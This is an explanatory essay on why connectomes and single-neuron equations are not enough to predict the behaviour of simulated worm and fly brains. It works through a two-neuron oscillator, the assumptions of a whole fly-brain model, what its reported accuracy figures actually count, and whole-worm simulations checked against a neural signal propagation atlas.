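# Why knowing how neurons work is not enough to predict what a simulated brain will do

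## Knowing the parts and predicting the whole

Whole-brain simulation is the attempt to compute what an animal's nervous system will do from a description of its cells and their connections. For the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* and the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, biologists have traced nearly every neuron and mapped which neurons contact which. Equations for single neurons are older than either map, and the simplest fit on one line. Nobody has yet derived the full behaviour of either animal by combining its map with these equations.

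A neuron is a cell that specialises in signalling. Signals from other cells raise or lower the voltage across its outer membrane. In most neurons, a large enough rise sets off a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels along a fibre to the neuron's synapses, the points of contact with other cells. At a chemical synapse, the spike releases a transmitter, a substance that pushes the receiving cell's voltage up (excitation) or down (inhibition). At an electrical synapse, or gap junction, current passes directly from one cell to the other. Neuromodulators, such as dopamine and neuropeptides (small protein-like molecules), change how neurons and synapses respond to other signals.

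A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) reserves the word for maps of a whole nervous system, or at least a whole brain. To make one, researchers preserve the tissue chemically and image it layer by layer with an electron microscope. Software then traces each cell through the images, and people correct its errors. The animal is dead by then, so the map records anatomy, such as the shapes of the cells and the number of contacts between them. Software can also predict from the images which transmitter a neuron uses. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) notes that the map omits how the neurons behave over time and how neuromodulators alter them.

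### How large the nervous systems are

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. *The beginning of connectomics* (Emmons, 2015) credits a 1986 paper by White and colleagues with the first complete set of synaptic connections for any animal. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* describes a later revision of that map, which leaves out the 20 neurons of the throat and 3 that have no synapses. The remaining 279 are connected by 6,393 chemical synapses and 890 gap junctions.

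The adult fly has several hundred times as many neurons. Dorkenwald and colleagues counted 139,255 neurons in one female's brain, with 54.5 million chemical synapses between them. A fly's central nervous system also includes a nerve cord, the insect's counterpart of a spinal cord, which controls the legs and wings. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, mapped a male's brain and cord together and found 166,691 neurons; the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) gives the published total as 166,700. Minnick and colleagues work from a female's brain and cord. Their figure of 172,433 includes 6,404 cells labeled non-neuronal; without those, the total is about 166,000.

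These fly maps are much more complete for neurons than for synapses. Berg and colleagues could assign 94 percent of the sending sites to a traced neuron but only 42 percent of the receiving sites, because many of the finest branches remain fragments that have not been joined to a neuron. Both ends belong to traced neurons in about 40 percent of individual synaptic connections. Strong connections between neurons still appear in the maps because they consist of many synapses, but weak ones can be missing.

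The usual estimate for the mouse brain is about 70 million neurons, which is probably too high. *The Absolute Number of Oligodendrocytes in the Adult Mouse Brain* reports 50.5 million for a common laboratory strain, compared with about 70 million in earlier work on Swiss mice. Herculano-Houzel, Messeder and colleagues (2015), in *When larger brains do not have more neurons*, counted between 38.9 and 63.6 million neurons per brain in 19 Swiss mice of the same age, excluding the olfactory bulb. Two healthy mice can therefore differ by nearly 25 million neurons. No complete mouse connectome exists. The largest densely reconstructed piece in *State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with roughly 120,000 neurons.

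### Four kinds of knowledge

People who say they understand a nervous system can mean different things. They may mean that they know the components and can write down how a single neuron or synapse responds to its input. They may mean that they have a running model, a program that joins all the components and produces activity. They may mean that the model correctly predicts what the animal does in a situation nobody used to build the model. Or they may mean that they can explain, in a way a person can follow, why the animal does this and what would have to change for it to do something else.

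Knowing how neurons work is not enough to run a simulation, which also needs the strength of every connection and its sign, meaning whether it excites or inhibits the receiving neuron. The fly maps contain neither, so modellers have to assume them. Dorkenwald and colleagues note that the existing fly simulations take strength to be proportional to synapse count and infer the sign from the predicted transmitter. These are reasonable guesses, and the simulations could not run without such guesses.

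A simulation can run and still be wrong about the animal. Minnick and colleagues gave every cell in their map the same simple spiking equation, using settings from an earlier model of the fly brain without any fitting. After writing down their criteria for success, they stimulated 15 pathways whose role in behaviour experimenters already knew. Seven met the criteria. The model also got some responses wrong within otherwise successful pathways, such as the response to water. The taste of water makes a thirsty fly extend its proboscis, but in the model the motor neuron for that movement did not fire. These results are much better than nothing for a model without fitting, but far from enough to trust it on a pathway nobody has tested.

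A model can make predictions without a detailed account of the parts, as in a worm study by Brennan and Proekt that eLife's *Why a brain is more than the sum of its parts* summarises. The activity of a given neuron varies greatly from worm to worm, even between genetically identical worms doing the same thing, and attempts to predict behaviour from each neuron's average activity failed. Brennan and Proekt instead modelled how the activity of the nervous system as a whole and the worm's behaviour change over time. Their model, built on one set of worms, predicted the behaviour of another set, but this success does little to explain what a particular neuron contributes.

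Zanichelli and colleagues make a related distinction between simulation and emulation. In their strict sense, a simulation only has to match a system's outputs, while an emulation must match them by reproducing their internal causes at a stated level of detail. They give the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. It may write convincingly in that person's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make up an answer.

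Explanation is the hardest of the four to get from a map. The worm's wiring has been public since 1986, but Emmons (2024) judged in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions* that the circuits behind its behaviour were still incompletely described and that the functions of many of its neurons were unknown.

### Two identical cells, three behaviours

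A circuit of two model neurons is small enough to work through completely. Each cell receives the same constant drive, each inhibits the other, and each tires with use, meaning that its response to a steady input sags. The equations for cell 1 are

τ·x₁′ = −x₁ + s − a·y₂ − b·f₁

T·f₁′ = −f₁ + y₁

with y₁ = max(0, x₁). A prime marks a rate of change. Here x₁ is the cell's internal state, roughly its voltage, and y₁ is its firing rate, which is zero whenever x₁ is negative. The tiredness f₁ follows the firing rate with a lag set by T. The drive is s, the strength of the inhibition is a, the strength of the tiring is b, and τ sets how quickly the cell responds. Cell 2 obeys the same equations with the labels exchanged. Muramatsu and Kori (2024), in *Bifurcation analysis of a two-neuron central pattern generator model*, analyse this circuit, the Matsuoka oscillator, as a model of the spinal circuits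 behind rhythmic movements such as walking.

With τ/T = 0.1 and b = 2, a single cell on its own produces no rhythm. Its rate jumps when the drive s comes on, falls as the cell adapts, and settles at s/(1 + b), a third of the drive. The rate falls without oscillating because (T − τ)²/(4τT) is 2.025, which meets Muramatsu and Kori's condition that this value be at least b.

Once the two cells are connected, changing only a changes how they behave, even though the cells themselves stay the same. At a = 1.05, both settle at the same steady rate, about a quarter of the drive. At a = 2, they alternate indefinitely, one firing while the other is silent. At a = 3.5, one cell fires steadily and the other never fires again; the starting state determines which one fires.

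Two short calculations show where the behaviour changes. While both cells are active, y equals x and the equations are linear. There is one balanced resting state, in which each cell fires at s/(1 + a + b). Whether the pair stays there depends on what happens to a small difference between the cells. Write D = x₁ − x₂ and F = f₁ − f₂, and subtract cell 2's equations from cell 1's. The drive cancels, leaving

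τ·D′ = (a − 1)·D − b·F

T·F′ = D − F

Mutual inhibition feeds the difference, since the cell that is ahead holds the other back and so receives less inhibition itself. Tiring works against the difference, but late. A linear pair of equations like this returns to zero exactly when two quantities have the right sign. The trace, (a − 1)/τ − 1/T, must be negative, which means a < 1 + τ/T. The determinant, (1 + b − a)/(τT), must be positive, which means a < 1 + b. With the numbers chosen here the limits are 1.1 and 3, so the lower one gives way first. At a = 1.05 a difference between the cells dies out. At a = 2 it grows. (The average of the two cells always settles, whatever a is, so only the difference matters.)

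The other calculation concerns the lopsided state, in which cell 1 has been firing and cell 2 has been silent for a long time. Cell 1 then behaves like a lone cell and fires at s/(1 + b), while cell 2 has fully recovered from its tiredness. The net input to cell 2 is s − a·s/(1 + b). If a is greater than 1 + b, this input is negative and cell 2 stays silent permanently; at a = 3.5 the value is −s/6. If a is smaller, the input becomes positive as cell 1 tires, and cell 2 starts firing again.

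So for 1 + τ/T < a < 1 + b, the circuit has no stable steady state. The balanced state is unstable, the lopsided states do not exist, and the drive prevents both cells from staying silent together. Activity cannot grow without limit either, so it has to keep changing. This much is proved, but when Muramatsu and Kori wrote, numerical runs showed the cycle repeating regularly and no theorem yet guaranteed that it would.

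We can also learn things from the inequalities that nobody would learn by inspecting a cell. Without tiring (b = 0), no value of a satisfies them, so inhibition alone does not make the rhythm, and we have already seen from the lone cell that tiring alone does not either. Muramatsu and Kori show that the ratio of the two cells' inputs must also lie between a/(1 + b) and (1 + b)/a, which for a = 2 is between two thirds and one and a half. If one cell's input is 60 percent stronger than the other's, the alternation stops, even though the cells and connections are unchanged.

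Animals have circuits of this type, which physiologists call half-centre oscillators after an idea of Thomas Graham Brown's. *Blue plaque review series* traces that idea through to modern experiments. In *Reciprocally inhibitory circuits operating with distinct mechanisms are differently robust to perturbation*, experimenters used drugs to isolate two neurons from a crab's stomach-control circuit. A computer read both voltages and injected the currents that inhibitory synapses would have carried, plus a current that helps a suppressed cell recover. The medicinal leech has natural pairs, and according to *Neural circuits controlling behavior and autonomic functions in medicinal leeches*, two of these pairs set the timing of its heartbeat. Several distinct membrane currents in the leech play the role of the single number b in the model, so the equations above greatly simplify the leech's circuit,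 but real circuits do depend on how their cells interact.

### Missing facts and hard consequences

The example was easier than a real nervous system in two respects. The first is that every number was available. In an animal, a connectome gives the number of synapses but not their strength, *a*, and inferring strength from the count is uncertain. Dorkenwald and colleagues mention that in some fly neurons an inhibitory synapse can have ten times the conductance of an excitatory one. An error of that size would matter in the two-cell circuit, which passes through all three of its behaviours while *a* rises by a factor of less than three and a half. Measuring the strength directly is also hard. *Quantitative prediction of intracellular dynamics and synaptic currents*, which tries to predict the activity of a pair of crab neurons from recordings, uses artificial synapses partly because experimenters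 can seldom measure the currents through natural ones while the circuit is intact. Other missing facts include gap junctions, which are not in the fly maps, and the neuromodulators present at a given moment. Zanichelli and colleagues add that recordings of undisturbed activity are often not enough to determine the unknown numbers.

Even if every fact about the neurons were known, predicting the network's behavior would still require working out how they act together. With two cells, each either active or silent, there are four combinations, and within each the equations are linear and can be solved by hand. With n such cells there are 2ⁿ combinations, or about 8 × 10⁹⁰ for a network the size of the worm's. A real network would visit very few of them, but finding out which ones is most of the problem. In a recurrent network, where connections form loops, we can't work forward from input to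 output one cell at a time, because each cell's activity affects the others and, through them, itself. A computer can simulate such a network, but each run follows only one starting state and one set of parameter values. For example, a run of the two-cell circuit at a = 2 shows the cells alternating, but it doesn't show that the alternation stops at a = 3.

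## How a whole-brain model is built from one cell's equation

To turn a connectome into a running program, a modeller needs a signed number for the effect of each neuron on every neuron it contacts, and a rule for how a neuron turns its inputs into spikes. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) combines them for 127,400 neurons of a female fly's brain. This is the earlier model whose settings Minnick and colleagues reused, and it is simple enough to check partly by hand.

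### From images to signed connections

The software that traces neurons through electron-microscope images sometimes splits one neuron in two or merges two into one, and people have to correct these errors. Mineault (2026) estimates in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that these corrections took 33 person-years for the first complete map of an adult fly's brain.

Another program searches the images for synapses and records each one as a pair of points, one on the sending cell and one on the receiving cell. In flies, a single sending site often faces several receiving cells, and each link counts as a separate synapse. Dorkenwald and colleagues put the whole brain at around 130 million synapses, more than twice the number their map assigns to pairs of traced neurons. Adding up the synapses from one neuron to another gives one count per pair. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster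 Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) ran the Shiu model on chips designed for spiking networks. Their version has about 50 million synapses grouped into about 15 million connections, so the average connection has only three or four synapses.

The counts still lack a sign. People can't reliably tell by eye which transmitter an insect synapse uses, but Eckstein, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster*, trained an artificial neural network to choose among six transmitters. The training data were small cubes of image around the sending sites of traced neurons, taken from a set of 3,025 whose transmitter was already known from other experiments. On neurons kept out of the training, the network classified 87 percent of individual synapses correctly. A fly neuron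 usually uses only one of these transmitters, so they then assigned each neuron the one predicted most often across its synapses, which raised the accuracy to 94 percent.

Shiu and colleagues used each neuron's transmitters to decide the sign of its connections. They treated acetylcholine as excitatory and GABA and glutamate as inhibitory. If more than half of a neuron's sending sites looked inhibitory, all of its connections got a minus sign. Neurons that release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine counted as excitatory.

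Under this rule, some transmitter errors do no harm. The network treats Kenyon cells, which store smell memories, as dopamine neurons. They actually use acetylcholine, but the rule counts both transmitters as excitatory. Other errors reverse a connection's effect. In Minnick and colleagues' network, a cell called APL excites the Kenyon cells because the software predicts that it releases acetylcholine. The real APL releases GABA, which inhibits them.

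The rule for glutamate matters more than any single error because about a quarter of the brain's neurons use glutamate. It can excite or inhibit the receiving cell, depending on that cell's receptors, which the images don't show. When Shiu and colleagues reran their model with glutamate as excitatory, bitter taste no longer suppressed the feeding response.

### Choosing a cell model

The signed counts stay the same whatever equation the cells obey. The choice of equation determines what else somebody has to measure.

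A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is a single point with a voltage. Input pushes the voltage up or down, and a leak pulls it back toward its resting value. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the program records a spike and resets the voltage, without computing the spike's shape. The neuron needs few parameters beyond a resting voltage, a threshold and a time constant for the leak.

The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out in 1952 for the giant nerve fibre of the squid, does compute the spike. It follows the channels that let charged atoms through the membrane:

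C·v′ = I − A·m³·h·(v − E₁) − B·n⁴·(v − E₂) − L·(v − E₃)

Here v is the voltage, C the membrane's capacity to store charge, and I the input current. A, B and L are the largest currents per volt that the sodium channels, the potassium channels and the leak can carry, and E₁, E₂ and E₃ are the voltages at which each current stops. The quantities m, h and n run from 0 to 1 and describe how far the channels' gates are open. Each cell therefore has seven constants to measure (C, A, B, L, E₁, E₂ and E₃), plus the speed at which each of the three gates opens and closes at every voltage. Experimenters find these speeds by holding a living cell at one voltage after another. Dorkenwald and colleagues' map has more than 8,400 cell types, so even if all cells of a type were identical, the seven constants alone would require nearly 59,000 measurements. Most neurons also have more kinds of channel than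 the squid's fibre.

A many-compartment model divides the neuron into short pieces, each with its own voltage and channels, with current flowing between neighbours. It can represent how an input far out on a thin branch can fade before it reaches the place where spikes start. The connectome supplies the shape of the branches, which point models leave out. But the modeller also needs the electrical resistance of the cell's interior and the density of every channel in every piece, and as Zanichelli and colleagues point out, electron microscopy reveals very little about channels. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, a critique of later claims about the fly model, says this would take guiding a glass electrode into one living neuron, learning how that cell type turns inputs into outputs, and repeating the process for thousands of types.

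Shiu and colleagues chose the integrate-and-fire cell, for which they could borrow nearly every number. The borrowed numbers come from quite different cells. For example, the resting and threshold voltages come from a model of the fly's heading circuit, and the synaptic time constant comes from a model of smell in the larva. Other modellers keep the wiring and adjust the missing numbers until the network performs a task.

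### The equations, and what one spike can do

Every neuron in the model obeys the same two equations:

τₘ·v′ = (V₀ − v) + g

τₛ·g′ = −g

The cell's voltage is v, its resting voltage is V₀, and g is the input still acting on the cell, in millivolts. When v passes the threshold, the cell spikes, v returns to rest, g returns to zero, and the cell can't fire again during a brief refractory period. After a short delay, g in each receiving cell jumps up or down, depending on the transmitter, by 0.275 mV times the number of synapses between the two cells.

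| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Resting and reset voltage, V₀ | −52 mV |
| Threshold | −45 mV |
| Membrane time constant, τₘ | 20 ms |
| Synaptic time constant, τₛ | 5 ms |
| Delay from spike to effect | 1.8 ms |
| Refractory period | 2.2 ms |
| Jump in g per synapse | 0.275 mV |

Suppose a silent cell receives one volley of simultaneous spikes that lifts g from zero to g₀. The input then fades as g₀·e^(−t/5), with t in milliseconds, and solving the voltage equation gives

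v − V₀ = (g₀/3)·(e^(−t/20) − e^(−t/5))

This voltage rises from zero, peaks after (20/3)·ln 4 ≈ 9.2 ms, and then falls back toward zero. Its peak is 0.158·g₀, less than a sixth of the input, because the input mostly decays before the slower membrane can respond fully.

The gap between rest and threshold is 7 mV, so g₀ must be at least 7/0.158, or about 44.4 mV. At 0.275 mV per synapse, this takes 162 excitatory synapses, all active at once.

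A connection of 10 synapses therefore raises the voltage by 0.43 mV, about 6 percent of the gap. Seventeen neurons with connections of this size would have to fire at once to make the receiving cell spike. A connection of 500 synapses gives a g₀ of 137.5 mV, enough to raise the voltage by almost 22 mV if there were no threshold. The cell reaches threshold about 1.2 ms after the input arrives, or 3 ms after the sender's spike once the delay is included. Because the reset also sets g to zero, one spike in the sender produces exactly one spike in the receiver.

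Most connections are on the weak side of this divide. Wang and colleagues report that they range from −2,405 to 1,897 synapses, but the majority are under 100 in size. Since 100 synapses raise the voltage by only 4.3 mV, most neurons in the model can't make another neuron fire with a single spike. Several neurons have to fire together, or one has to fire repeatedly.

During steady firing, g averages 0.275 mV times the number of synapses, times the firing rate, times 5 ms, and the voltage settles around the same average. Ten synapses each active 100 times a second keep the cell 1.4 mV above rest. Keeping it at threshold takes about 5,100 synaptic events a second, for example from 51 synapses each active 100 times a second. Irregular input can reach threshold with somewhat fewer events, because those that happen to bunch together push the voltage over it.

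Shiu and colleagues tuned only one number, the 0.275 mV. They chose it so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, a motor neuron called MN9 fires at about 80 percent of its maximum. MN9 lifts the rostrum, the largest segment of the fly's proboscis. Because the number scales every connection in the brain equally, tuning it could do little to fit the model to particular results. However, the tuning did set MN9's response to sugar at this rate, so the model didn't predict that response independently.

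Shiu and colleagues also tried other values. With the number 30 percent lower, a silent cell needs 231 simultaneous synapses to fire instead of 162, and with it 30 percent higher, the cell needs 125. After they adjusted the strength of the sensory input to compensate, the share of correct predictions fell from 91 percent to 85 and 88 percent. One pathway was more sensitive to the change, as the water-sensing neurons lost much of their ability to activate MN9 at the lower value.

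### Feeding and grooming, in the model and in live flies

To run an experiment on the model, researchers make a chosen group of neurons fire at random moments, at a set average rate, and count the spikes in the other neurons. Shiu and colleagues ran each experiment 30 times. Each run simulates one second and takes about five minutes on one processor thread. To silence a neuron, they deleted its outputs. They could do much the same in live flies with optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that a laser can switch them on or off.

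Shiu and colleagues began with sugar sensing, about which much was already known. Stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons on one side activated MN9 more strongly on the opposite side, which fits the way a fly curves its proboscis towards food. They then shuffled the connection weights at random across the network. MN9 responded in every run with the real weights, but in 1 run out of 100 with shuffled weights. The wiring clearly matters here, though the comparison somewhat favours the real network, because they had chosen the 0.275 mV to make that network respond at exactly this rate of input.

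Earlier experiments had found ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger proboscis extension. In the model, all ten responded to sugar, and eight activated MN9 when stimulated directly. Five of the ten types are necessary for a fly to respond to sugar, but silencing them in the model reduced MN9's firing by more than 20 percent for only three of the five. The model was therefore better at identifying which cells take part than which are necessary. Up to 455 neurons in the model responded to strong sugar input, and the results for the ten known types don't show whether the rest respond in a fly.

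A more demanding test concerned taste neurons identified by a receptor called Ir94e. Earlier work had suggested that these neurons attract flies to low salt, but nobody had described their effect on the proboscis. In the model, they inhibited MN9. When Shiu and colleagues activated them with light in live flies, fewer flies extended the proboscis to weak sugar water. The model also predicted that bitter-sensing neurons could completely stop the response to strong sugar while the Ir94e neurons could not, and this was true in the flies. This test is probably the best evidence in the study, because the result was new and went against what people expected.

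For water, Shiu and colleagues picked six neurons that were necessary for the response in the model and five that responded to water but were not necessary. They then silenced each in thirsty flies. Five of the six were necessary in the flies, and four of the five were not. The sample is small, but the model was right about nine of the eleven neurons, while giving the same answer for every neuron would have been right about six at most. In the model, sugar and water also activated many of the same cells, which suggested that sugar-sensing neurons might help a fly respond to plain water. When the researchers silenced the sugar-sensing neurons, fewer flies extended the proboscis to water.

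The grooming circuit, which had not been used to tune the model, served as a check on it. Touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna excite brain cells called aBN1 and aBN2, and these excite the descending neurons aDN1 and aDN2, which make the fly sweep its antennae with its front legs. The model has no legs or nerve cord, so "grooming" in the model means only that aDN1 or aDN2 fires. Driving 147 of the touch neurons activated all four of these cell types. Apart from aDN1 itself, only three neurons reduced aDN1's firing by more than 20 percent when silenced, and all three belonged to the known circuit.

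The grooming circuit also gave a result that synapse counts alone would not predict. One group of touch neurons, JO-CE, makes 103 synapses onto aBN1, and another, JO-F, makes 78. By the sum for steady firing, 78 synapses are enough to bring aBN1 to threshold once the JO-F cells fire about 65 times a second, so both groups should activate it. In the model, only JO-CE did so strongly, and recordings from aBN1 in live flies showed the same difference. Inhibition may explain this, since JO-F in the model also excites three apparently inhibitory neurons that contact aBN1, and silencing them lets JO-F activate aBN1. Shiu and colleagues had not yet tested that explanation in a fly.

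### What the 95 percent counts

News coverage of the model often cites an accuracy of 95 percent. The website Human Progress reposted a statement that the model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy". Wright, in *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind-Uploading?*, writes that the virtual neurons' firing matches that of a real fly brain with 95 percent accuracy, and attributes the figure to Eon Systems, a brain-emulation company that now employs Shiu.

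Shiu and colleagues give no such overall figure. It probably comes from a screen in which they activated 106 types of neuron with light, one at a time, and checked whether the flies lifted the rostrum. They drove the same types in the model at 50 spikes a second and counted any firing of MN9 as a "yes".

| | Flies lifted the rostrum | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| MN9 fired in the model | 10 | 1 |
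| MN9 stayed silent | 4 | 91 |

The model was right for 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent. But only 14 types made the flies lift the rostrum, so answering "no" every time would have been right for 87 percent. The table gives a better idea of the model's skill. It correctly identified 10 of the 14 effective types with one false alarm, whereas 11 types picked at random would include one or two effective ones on average. That is impressive for a model with one tuned number, though the result depends somewhat on the settings. Driving the cells at 200 spikes a second added five false alarms.

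Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91 percent agreed with experiment, or 84 percent without the screen. The predictions are mostly yes-or-no answers about whether a neuron responds, activates another or is necessary. The percentages therefore do not measure how closely firing in the model matches firing in the fly, although Wright's description implies that they do. Shiu and colleagues expect the model's absolute firing rates to be wrong, so they compare only broad differences between conditions. The percentages also do not measure how well the model would predict what a fly does next when left to itself. Shiu and colleagues reported the 91 percent for the brain model alone, before anybody had given it a body, but Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, credits Eon's simulated fly with "91% behavior accuracy".

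### What the model assumes

All cells in the model are identical apart from their connections. They have the same threshold, leak and delay, and the model leaves out their shape. Some real fly neurons never spike and instead signal through gradual changes in voltage, but in the model they spike like the rest.

Each neuron in the model also has a single sign, which is probably wrong for some neurons. *Single-Cell Transcriptomic Reveals Dual and Multi-Transmitter Use in Neurons Across Metazoans* examined gene activity in 7,102 neurons of the fly larva and found markers for both GABA and acetylcholine in 361 of them, about 5 percent. Active genes don't prove that a cell releases both transmitters, but if a cell does, neither a plus nor a minus sign describes it correctly.

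The model has no gap junctions, since the fly maps lack them. Its neurons are also silent unless something drives them, whereas many real neurons fire spontaneously. Inhibition therefore loses one of its main effects, which is to reduce spontaneous firing. An inhibitory connection of 500 synapses lowers a resting cell to about −74 mV, but the cell was not firing anyway, so its output to other cells does not change. One result from the screen is probably an example of this. Activating a neuron called Phantom makes a fly extend its proboscis, but in the model it did nothing. Phantom inhibits a second neuron, Scapula, which in turn inhibits Roundup, a neuron that drives MN9. Shiu and colleagues suspect that Phantom works by releasing Roundup from Scapula's inhibition. In the model Scapula is already silent, so inhibiting it has no effect on Roundup.

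The model can't learn because its connections never change, and it has no hunger or thirst. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) lists these among the main omissions and adds that real flies respond differently to the same stimulus depending on their state. Shiu and colleagues relied on this in their experiments. They dried flies out for three hours before testing their response to water, and let them drink their fill before testing how the Ir94e neurons affect the response to sugar, but the model had no setting for either condition.

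The model also leaves out neuromodulators, and at least one error seems to come from this. Activating or silencing a neuron called Usnea strongly affects feeding in live flies, but neither made a difference in the model. Shiu and colleagues guessed that Usnea signals with a neuropeptide, so they reduced, in that cell type only, the activity of a gene needed to make neuropeptides. The flies then behaved as if Usnea had been silenced, even though its synapses, the only part of it that the model represents, were still there.

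## What a wiring diagram leaves out, as the worm shows

To find out how often neurons signal without synapses, as Usnea seems to, experimenters need to activate neurons one at a time and watch the rest of the brain respond. They have done this on a large scale in *C. elegans*, which is also the animal whose wiring diagram modellers have had the longest.

Modellers still can't simulate the worm's whole nervous system, as Haspel, Boyden and colleagues point out in *To reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (2023). Its wiring diagram was published in 1986, but in *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2009), Varshney, Chen and Paniagua still judged the available versions inaccurate and incomplete, and they produced a revised map of 279 neurons.

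The worm's neurons also behave differently from those in the fly model. As *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* explains, most of them don't spike. Their voltage rises and falls smoothly, and the amount of transmitter they release changes with it. A modeller therefore has to know how strongly each neuron affects the next across a range of voltages, rather than just counting spikes.

### Simulated worms

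OpenWorm, an open-source project that began in 2011, has the most ambitious aim. Its members want to build a virtual worm with all 959 cells of the adult body, including the muscles, gut and reproductive system, and to have its behaviour emerge from the physics of those cells.

In February, OpenWorm (2026) published a roadmap that describes its worm simulation as it runs today. The simulation has 302 neurons, all identical apart from their connections, which drive 95 muscles in a soft body. It represents the body and its surroundings as about 100,000 particles. Signals pass from the neurons to the muscles but not back, so the simulated worm can't feel a touch or sense its own posture. It has no working organs yet, and neuropeptides are still being planned.

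The simulated body bends, and waves travel along it as they do in a crawling worm. OpenWorm reports that the body's speed, curvature and wave frequency are within 15 percent of the real animal's. This figure needs caution because the roadmap also describes the simulations as 15 milliseconds long. A real worm crawling at 0.15 mm a second covers about two thousandths of a millimetre in that time. A run this short can't contain a full crawling wave, so it can't test the wave's frequency. The roadmap also lists the software for comparing simulated and real movement as broken.

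BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, covers less of the animal in more detail. It models 136 of the worm's 302 neurons. It works in a closed loop, so the simulated body's movement changes what the neurons sense (Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe, 2026, *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*). Morrison and Young (2025), in *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, say that the model moves forward realistically towards an attractive target, and that machine learning set many of its parameters with an emphasis on coordinated forward movement. The model therefore moves this way partly because the modellers tuned it to. A real worm also reverses, turns, lays eggs and learns.

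Morrison and Young's own model is smaller still. It simulates 15 neurons that help drive forward and backward crawling, and reproduces the irregular way a worm switches between the two. However, it takes the activity of 112 other neurons from recordings of living worms instead of computing what reaches these 15 cells from the rest of the brain.

None of these models reproduces the whole animal. Haspel and colleagues credit OpenWorm with a large step in the right direction and attribute the shortfall to a lack of suitable data. They argue that the interactions between a worm's neurons have to be measured and cannot be inferred from its behaviour, because many different sets of neuronal properties produce the same behaviour.

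### Activating one neuron at a time

The first attempts to check the connectome against neural activity used recordings of undisturbed worms. The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* reports that in 2021 researchers became able to identify individual neurons in such recordings and found no correlation between the neurons' activity and the connectome. Some neuroscientists refused to believe the result. But these recordings can't show what causes what, because two neurons may be active together when a third drives both, and a strong connection won't show up if the sending neuron is quiet during the recording.

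Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, directly measured how activating one neuron affects the others. They engineered worms in which light can activate any neuron, and in which a protein glows more brightly when calcium in a neuron rises, a sign that the neuron is active. Other coloured proteins let them identify each neuron. They held each worm still under a microscope, aimed a neuron-sized spot of laser light at one neuron for up to half a second, and watched the others. Thirty seconds later they stimulated another neuron.

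They recorded 113 worms for up to 40 minutes each, which allowed at most about 9,000 activations. With each activation they could test all the other neurons in view, so they were able to measure 23,433 pairs, 66 percent of those possible among the 188 neurons of the head. They tested some pairs only once and others as many as 59 times.

To decide whether a pair was functionally connected, Randi and colleagues compared the second neuron's activity after the first was stimulated with its activity in recordings without stimulation. They set the threshold so that about 5 percent of the accepted pairs would be false positives. Only 1,310 pairs, about 6 percent, passed. A separate test identified pairs that reliably failed to respond, but many of the other 94 percent passed neither test, so whether they are connected is unknown.

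Direct wiring made a functional connection between two neurons more likely, and the likelihood fell with each extra step through the network. But in many directly wired pairs, one neuron reliably failed to respond to the other. Among pairs that did show a response, the shortest wired route averaged 2.1 steps, counting a direct connection as one step. Signals must therefore often pass through at least one neuron in between, or travel without using the wires.

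Because of these indirect routes, comparing responses with synapse counts alone would be unfair to the map. A count describes a single connection, while a measured response includes every route from one neuron to the other. Randi and colleagues therefore simulated the entire wired network. They took the strengths from synapse counts, predicted the signs from gene activity, and used common assumptions for the timing. They then activated each model neuron in turn and fitted a straight line between the predicted and measured responses:

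ΔF/F₀ = m·ΔV

Here ΔV is the predicted peak change in the receiving neuron's voltage, ΔF/F₀ is the measured relative change in its brightness, and m converts one into the other. They scored the fit by

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average response)

A perfect prediction gives an R² of 1, while guessing the average response for every pair gives 0. The simulation's R² was below 0, so it did worse than that guess, which uses no information about the wiring.

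Randi and colleagues then adjusted the strengths and signs to fit the measurements, without adding connections missing from the map. Agreement improved but was still poor. They also repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms with a defect in releasing neuropeptides. The mutants' responses matched the anatomy better than those of the other worms, but the match was again poor. Wrong strengths and missing peptide signals therefore each seem to explain only part of the disagreement.

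Some of the rest could come from the simulation, because, as Randi and colleagues acknowledge, its assumptions about timing and other properties may be wrong. But we can see without a simulation that many wired pairs don't respond.

Synapse counts also poorly predicted which neurons are active together in an undisturbed worm, and the simulation did somewhat better. Combining the measured responses gave the best predictions, especially when Randi and colleagues assumed that six particular neurons drive the others. OpenWorm plans to use the same atlas as a test and will require a correlation above 0.5 between simulated and measured connectivity. This target is modest, since a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation.

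The experiment has limits. The genetic changes made the worms sluggish even before anyone immobilised them, averaging 0.02 mm a second instead of 0.15. Randi and colleagues also activated only one neuron at a time, so the atlas can't show what happens when two signals arrive together.

### Strengths, signs and gap junctions

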